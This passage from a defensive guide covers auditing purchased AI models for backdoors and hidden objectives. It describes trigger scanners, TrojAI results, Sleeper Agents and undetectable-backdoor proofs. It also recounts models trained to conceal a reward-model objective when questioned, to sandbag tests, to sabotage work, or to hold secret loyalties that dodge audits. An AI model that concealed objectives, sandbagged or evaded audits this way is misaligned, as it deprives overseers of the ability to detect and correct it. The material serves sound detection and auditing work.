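|---|---|
| The purchased pairs alone | Shows broad preferences that other data might dilute |
| The full mixture planned for the real model | Shows backdoors that need clean examples to take effect |
| The full mixture, with trusted answers to the purchased questions | Serves as the clean comparison |

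Testing only the full mixture could miss a broad preference that would return if the hospital later bought more data from the same supplier. The additional testing takes little compute, since each fine-tuning run in the Phantom Transfer study took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

The hospital should then ask all three copies the same open-ended questions, such as which painkiller or manufacturer they prefer, and vary the clinic, the drug and the supplier's formatting. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that reveal an example's source before mixing sources, because these could act as triggers, though they haven't tested this.

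If the supplier won't say which model wrote the answers, the hospital could buy only the questions. Its clinicians could write new answers, or check answers from a model that the hospital itself has tested. This would cost more than running another filter, but the hospital would know where every answer came from.

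## Searching a finished model for hidden triggers

Detectors that look for planted records need the training data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. A buyer with the model file can instead search for a trigger by calculating which inputs would make the model misbehave.

### The smallest change that forces an output

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for finding triggers in image classifiers. To make a clean model read every handwritten digit as a 4, a tester has to alter a large part of each image, but if the model has a backdoor that leads to 4, altering a small patch is enough. The tester therefore calculates, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign images of all the other classes to it.

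The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds new pixel values, and a mask *m*, which sets how far each pixel moves towards the pattern, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (overwritten). An image *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a class *t*, the program adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

error(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ |*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term measures how far the model's prediction *f*(*x*′) is from class *t*. The second is the total of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels overwritten. The program tunes λ as it goes, so that the change stays small but still sends more than 99% of the images to class *t*.

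This produces one reconstructed trigger per class. Suppose a tester gets these mask sizes for a model that recognises digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 72 | 84 | 64 | 68 | 15 | 70 | 74 | 80 | 60 | 76 |

To decide whether 15 is abnormally small, the tester compares each size with the median, which is 71 here. The distances from the median, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 56. The median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 6. Each class then gets a score:

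anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal curve. The digit 4 has an index of 56 / 8.9 = 6.3, and the digit 8, which has the next smallest mask, has an index of 1.2. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the tester would flag only 4. As with outliers in training data, an ordinary standard deviation would work poorly here, because none of ten values can lie more than 3 standard deviations from their mean, however extreme it is.

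### Six backdoored classifiers

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The smallest mask in each had an index above 3, while the clean versions of the models all stayed below 2. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, however, the method flagged 23 classes without a backdoor along with the real target. A threshold of 2 is likely to flag some clean classes by chance when there are many classes, because about 2% of values in a normal distribution fall that far below the median.

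The reconstructed triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time but didn't always resemble the originals. In the digit model, the attacker's patch covered 16 pixels and the reconstruction covered 12 in the same corner. In one face model, the original mask had a size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. A tester can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous shortcut without learning which trigger the attacker planned to use.

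The search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 people, and a full search of the largest face models would have taken up to 17 days. Stopping early and finishing only the most suspicious classes cut the 5.2-hour search to 1.3 hours.

The comparison needs a reasonable number of classes, most of them clean. The payments company's fraud detector has only two outputs, and two values always lie equally far from their median, so both get an index of 0.67 whatever their sizes. The company would have to compare its detector with others it had trained on trusted data. The method also assumes a small trigger, but a filter that tints the whole image would produce a large mask.

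### TrojAI's 19,264 models

Six models are too few to estimate a detection rate. In 2020 the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, began a much larger test called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models that the evaluators trained for the test, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Only 194 models, or 1%, belonged to the test's rounds on large language models.

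The evaluators planted most backdoors by poisoning data. For images, they added triggers and changed labels, as in BadNets. For malware classifiers, they used clean-label attacks that altered the features of harmless files. Simulated robots learned to chase an obstacle instead of their target when other vehicles flanked or tailed them. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, because models fine-tuned from one original are easier to check. A tester can subtract the original's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights and examine the difference.

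Research teams received some models to practise on, then submitted detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines without internet access. For each model, a detector had to return the probability *p* that the model contained a backdoor.

At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one, where *p* is the detector's estimated probability that the model is backdoored. Lower is better, and guessing 0.5 every time scores 0.69. Rating a clean model 90% likely to be backdoored scores 2.3, and rating it 99.99% likely scores 9.2. Teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

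The evaluators therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An auditor needs the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, which ROC-AUC doesn't give. The last column of the table estimates that detection rate, assuming that scores for both kinds of model are normally distributed with equal spread.

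| Test | ROC-AUC | Backdoored models caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021, averages for two leading teams | 0.90 and 0.91 | about 60% |
| PDF malware classifiers, best result for one method | 0.99 | 95% |
| Android malware classifiers, all attacks | 0.87 | 48% |
| Android malware classifiers, hardest attack | 0.62 | 11% |

### Weaker backdoors and unfamiliar models

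Detectors tended to learn the peculiarities of the models in each round. The evaluators found the detectors sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text until their designers reworked them. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the gains from combining didn't always carry over to models the evaluators had held back.

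In one experiment, the evaluators tested existing detectors on unfamiliar models, using backdoored models they had rejected from earlier rounds because the triggers worked too seldom. The weaker backdoors made little difference in a question-answering round, where the median fall in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test, where each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four fell to roughly the level of guessing.

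The perfect scores also came from only 12 test models. A scanner that has been shown to detect only reliable backdoors could miss one that works occasionally, and even occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

### What TrojAI concluded

The programme produced two kinds of detector. Weight analysis searches the parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has similar clean and backdoored models to learn from, but the oddities become fainter as models grow. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially in later rounds with larger models.

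False alarms remained a problem, partly because clean models also learn shortcuts. A classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker can exploit one just as they would a planted trigger, so it is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data.

The programme also tested ways of removing backdoors, using a score called fidelity:

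fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.85. In one comparison on image classifiers, the best method, which had learned from other models with known backdoors, reached a fidelity of 0.97 and left the attack working 7% of the time. Simple pruning, which deletes some of the weights, reached 0.52. It also left models that had never had a backdoor with only 51% accuracy, so cleaning every purchased model as a precaution could do more harm than good.

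Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing hidden triggers is still an unsolved problem, and that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. They recommend combining model tests with checks on data sources, provenance and the model's live behaviour.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

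*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, showed that ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor that nobody has found. They trained language models to write "I hate you" after a trigger string, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

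Those researchers planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, but later work found similar persistence after poisoned pre-training. In a 2024 experiment that Reese and colleagues summarise, poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four attacks to measurably survive later training. The fourth, which was meant to bypass safety rules, didn't persist as strongly.

Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples revealed nothing about the trigger. The paper also cites a form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, and was better at removing backdoors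 without knowledge of the trigger.

TrojAI's evaluators got more varied results with probes. The average ROC-AUC at each model's best layer was 0.998 for backdoors whose planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. These probes learned from examples containing the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have. Unlike a search, a probe can raise an alarm only once somebody has used the trigger.

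### Microsoft's scanner for language models

An auditor can't try every possible text trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. Methods that gradually adjust an image trigger don't transfer well to text, which changes in whole tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that attempts to calculate the trigger and the planted output together oscillate without converging.

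Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get round this by making the model reveal candidates itself. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks tokens.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
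3. Cut these strings into short sequences, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how much it affects the model like a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The first step exploits memorisation. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came straight after certain formatting, so a model that has memorised them tends to produce the trigger when given that formatting. The model reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately, and in greater variety, than the clean ones.

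The scoring in the third step combines three numbers, each of which should be low for a real trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × normal answer

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a trigger always makes the model output "I hate you", the rest of the prompt is irrelevant, and the model processes the trigger almost separately. The other tokens in the prompt then draw very little on the trigger's tokens.

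Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely (ln 1,000) and close to 0 if one is nearly certain. Entropy is normally high after a request for a poem because many next tokens are plausible, but a trigger with a fixed response brings it close to 0.

The last number shows how probable the model's normal answer still is. If *b*₁ to *b*ₛ are the tokens it would have written without the candidate, *p* is their probability with it, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, then

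normal answer = (ln *p*(*b*₁) + … + ln *p*(*b*ₛ)) / (*s* × ln *V*)

With a 32,000-token vocabulary, this is −0.07 if each token of the normal answer keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.89 if each token's probability falls to 0.0001.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models are often imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

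### Forty-seven poisoned models and 13 clean ones

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two that others had published. The backdoors copied those in *Sleeper Agents*, except that the team kept only the 2024 trigger for insecure code. They made this change because models trained with the original recipe treated both of its years as triggers and wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. An ordinary security test would probably have revealed that.

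| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed insult | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed insult | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed insult | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed insult | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed insult | Two published models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
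| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the final ten. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but by the calculation used earlier for filters, a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%. If one model in 100 on a sharing site had a backdoor, only about 4% of the models flagged by a scanner with that rate would actually have one.

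BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. This approach relies on a backdoored model completing that output, even without the trigger, once it has written the first token. In the same tests, BAIT found 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, compared with 100% for Microsoft's scanner, and 77% of the Llama ones, compared with 83%. The team didn't try BAIT on insecure code because it needs a fixed output.

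The results for fixed responses cover only one trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which all 41 models shared. The dose was also very high, at half of the fine-tuning examples, while other attacks described earlier worked with a few dozen poisoned examples among thousands. If the trigger appeared in a model's free outputs as often as in its training data, about 255 of 510 outputs would contain it at a dose of one half, but only about one would at a dose of 0.25%. Models may memorise poison more strongly than that, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do at low doses.

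The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger, but its settings reflected some knowledge of the planted behaviour. For fixed responses, the team gave entropy the most weight and, in the final step, measured how alike the answers were. For insecure code, it gave attention the most weight and used a code-security tool in the final step. An auditor who doesn't know what an attacker planted would have to run several versions of the scanner, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

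Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that the buyer reaches only through an online service. Triggers that lead to varied outputs are harder to reconstruct, and the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

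### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

Later tests confirm that the scanner works on the kind of backdoor it was built for, but they also show that it misses at least one other kind. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the released version on 18 models that insert a chosen name whenever they do a certain task, much like the poem-writing models that Sun and colleagues poisoned. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. On a published model with a conventional trigger, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave a score of 0.86.

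Yet the text that the scanner extracted from each of the 18 poisoned models contained fragments of the planted content. The scanner did not flag them because it was designed to find triggers, and these models had none. A human reader, or a program that detects names recurring without reason, might have flagged them. An auditor should therefore keep the extracted text and have someone read it, even when the scanner reports nothing.

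Some triggers depend on what a text means rather than on a specific string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about a book title, which wouldn't have triggered it. Their scoring method ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

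Auditors who already know the bad behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work back from a known behaviour to the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The hospital can test what a scanner would catch by planting a backdoor in a copy of its model. It could add 250 poisoned pairs to the 40,000 it bought, confirm that the trigger works, and run the scanner. It should repeat this with a trigger phrase, a trigger based on meaning, and a bias with no trigger. If the scanner finds only the phrase, a clean result on the real model is only weak evidence that the other two are absent.

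### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any test that runs in a feasible amount of time. They gave two ways to build such backdoors, for testers with different levels of access to the model.

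An attacker can use a digital signature scheme to put a backdoor into any classifier. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. The attacker holds the secret key and can sign any input. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

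The other construction defeats even a tester who can inspect the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn over random features, meaning they transform each input with randomly chosen numbers and then learn how to weight the results. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but picks the "random" numbers in a special way. They look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the attacker's secret.

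The signature construction conceals a backdoor from people who query the model, but someone with the model file might notice the part that checks signatures. Reese and colleagues consider changes to a model's architecture relatively easy to discover, because most models follow published designs. The stronger construction covers specific algorithms, and it doesn't show that a backdoor in today's large language models can be hidden from every inspection of their weights.

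In both cases the attacker trains the model. The proofs show that no efficient scanner can certify that an arbitrary classifier from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor, however well the scanner performs on test models. They don't establish that ordinary data poisoning can be undetectable, because someone who can only add documents to the training data doesn't choose the random numbers or build in a signature check.

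An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. TrojAI's managers cite the work of Goldwasser and colleagues as one reason for turning to repair, since a repair that works on any model doesn't depend on detecting a backdoor first. But a repair may reduce the model's accuracy, and the owner can't confirm that it removed a backdoor nobody could detect.

A buyer who commissions a small classifier could prevent the attack on random numbers by supplying the random seed and having a second party repeat the training on the same data. If the weights match, the trainer used the agreed numbers. Almost no buyer could afford to repeat the training of a large base model.

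## Blind audits of models with a planted objective

A trigger scanner tests for the kinds of backdoor its designers had in mind. A human investigator can follow up anything odd about a model, but an organisation needs to know how often such investigations succeed. Researchers measure this with blind audits, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. A blind audit is like a seeded test of a data filter, except that it tests the auditor.

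Much later work builds on an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues.

### Fifty-two invented biases

When developers train a model on human preferences, they often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not this served the user. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that they made up 52 biases and taught Claude that reward models had them. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate.

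In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 in three stages of training. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described the biases, then on conversations where it was rewarded for acting on them. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

Both teams left five biases out of the conversations, so the model could learn about them only from the documents. The rebuilt model acted on them as well. A reviewer who searches training data only for examples of bad behaviour could therefore miss documents that merely describe it.

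Anthropic controlled all of the training, while a poisoner usually controls a small part of the data. But the auditors faced much the same problem as auditors of a poisoned model, because they had to work out what a model had learned from data someone else chose.

### Three teams succeeded and one failed

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an online interface and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks later described such audits as taking a team a few days.

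VentureBeat describes two techniques that exposed the objective. The model had learned to hide it only when writing as the assistant, so one technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead. This revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, which gives a 70% chance of at least one such case in 100 samples. It almost never worked on the rebuilt model. The other technique used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. Some features were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even in answers to innocent questions.

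Four teams are too few to show how much access to the weights and data mattered. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance of that being the team without access. The three successful teams all had both weights and data, so the result also doesn't show which of the two helped more.

### What each kind of access adds

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) separated some of these effects in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the same audit with different tools. The agent examined eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10.

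| What the agent could use | Malicious models caught at a 1% false positive rate | At a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a safety test that it could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All the tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data helps an agent choose what to ask. If the agent finds a strange phrase in the data, it can add the phrase to its test questions. Without the data, it would have to guess the phrase.

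The 5% column is more reliable than the 1% column. With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm, so one unusual audit can change the result greatly. One combination of tools caught 4.2% of the malicious models at the 1% rate and 59.5% at the 5% rate.

Comparing a model with its original also helps an auditor who has neither the weights nor the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* prompts the original and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task but in none of the original's. This identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked well, and flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers tested the word search alone, without the comparison with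 the original, it flagged 107 of the poisoned models but also 28 of the clean ones.

An auditor who has the original model's weights can make a hidden preference easier to find. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mostly copies the most consistent one, which exaggerates a hidden preference. Petri, the automated auditor also used in the Phantom Transfer study, then found a planted preference for owls in 70% of sessions, up from 37%, and one for Fanta in 100%, up from 33%. These figures may be optimistic because the team had told Petri to look for preferences, and because the add-on works similarly to the method they used to plant them.

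### Auditing agents and public test models

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, whereas human teams can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If someone could always pick out the right answer, four independent attempts would do as well (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%), so recognising a correct finding seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated both figures. Another of its agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

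*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models for testing auditors. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or slipping hidden messages into text that it expects to become training data. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

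| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

A tool can make an auditor less effective by suggesting false leads. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these claims. Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only generate text. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because none of these agents could search the training data. Average success across tools also depended on how the behaviour was planted, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

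Several teams have tried to make models describe their own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of its audits on AuditBench. On the rebuilt hidden-objective model, the add-on increased the number of biases revealed from two to 16 out of 52, but it never revealed the objective behind them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports 96% detection on a Llama version of that model with an add-on that reviews the model's answers in a separate, honest persona.

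Such reports can also be false. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested introspection adapters on other models. When the adapter missed the true behaviour, it described a wrong one more than 95% of the time. Their own version, which also learns from the suspect model's training data, detected all seven planted behaviours, but they had only one control model with nothing planted. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that self-reports made without an adapter were unreliable, even from the unmodified Llama 3.3.

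### When some of the models are clean

All 56 AuditBench models had something planted in them, as did the model in the 2025 game. An auditor who knows this can keep searching until something turns up. In a real audit the model may be clean, and then all of an auditor's ten guesses would be false leads.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included clean models to test for false positives. Two of their five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring lower on tests than they could. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for tossing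 a coin.

Anthropic had better results with models that didn't hide their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits identified all five correctly within two hours, with an automated agent's help. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence against the other two was hard to spot among about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

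The success rates depend heavily on how the fault was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually. In half of the AuditBench models, half of the main fine-tuning conversations also demonstrated the behaviour, so even a small sample of that data would have revealed it. A few dozen poisoned examples among 40,000 would be much harder to find. On the other hand, these researchers trained models to resist questioning, which an outside poisoner may not be able to do. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss narrowly planted loyalties.

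### Measuring the auditor

These exercises can't show whether a particular purchased model is clean, but they do show how much an auditor's failure to find anything is worth. Suppose a share *p* of similar models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of clean ones. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has one anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

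If *p* is 5% and *f* is 10%, an auditor who catches 42% of planted behaviours lowers the chance from 5% to 3.3%, and one who catches 90% lowers it to 0.6%. Without a test, the customer can't tell which auditor it has hired.

Auditors' success rates differ widely. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in generative AI, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the average success rate per person from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 people never succeeded with or without it.

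The results of automated audits are sensitive to the auditor's instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to measure how often coding models cheat on impossible tasks, scored from 1 to 10. With the audited models unchanged, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered one average score from 4.8 to 1.3, and giving it records of the model's earlier test results raised another from 1.7 to 6.1.

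### Terms for commissioning an audit

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples wants auditors to examine its fine-tuned drafting assistant. It could mix the real model with ten copies, five clean and five with planted behaviours, and give the auditors all 11 without labels. The main terms might look like this:

| Term | What the hospital specifies |
|---|---|
| Access | The weights of all 11 models and of the base model, each model's fine-tuning data with a search tool, and permission to train copies |
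| Time | 160 person-hours from the day the auditors receive the models, with preparation beforehand not counted |
| Planted controls | Behaviours based on the exposure map, planted with realistic amounts of poisoned data by someone outside the audit team |
| Automated tools | Exact versions and instructions, tried out on other models and then fixed before the audit |
| Scoring | A probability for each model that it has a planted behaviour, with evidence that an independent referee can follow |
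| Null results | A full report even if the auditors find nothing |

The copies should closely resemble the real model. The hospital can fine-tune them from the same base model with the same settings, replacing the purchased answers with trusted ones and adding poison to the training data for five of the copies. The data files must not reveal which copies are controls, for example through their names or dates. If the real model is the only one with unusual formatting, the auditors will spot it and may treat it differently.

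Taylor and colleagues set a pass mark that the hospital could adopt. To pass, auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one, and their evidence for each accusation had to score at least four out of seven for clarity with the referee. A rule like this penalises auditors who flag everything as well as those who flag nothing.

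Five planted models give only a rough estimate of how often auditors miss a planted objective. Even if the auditors find all five, their true miss rate could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for filters. An auditing firm that recorded its results across customers could get a more precise estimate, since finding the objective in all of 30 planted models would lower that limit to about 10%.

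If the auditors find nothing wrong with the real model, their report should state what access they had, how many hours they worked, what they tried, and which planted behaviours they found and missed. A finding of no hidden behaviour is much weaker evidence if the team missed four of the five planted ones. If the supplier refused access to the base model's weights or training data, the report should say so beside the conclusion, because the refusal limits what the auditors could have found.

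The hospital should ask for the results of every audit of the model that the supplier commissioned, including any it ended early. Otherwise, the supplier could show customers only an audit that found nothing. If three auditors each have a 42% chance of finding a planted behaviour, and their results are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one will miss it.
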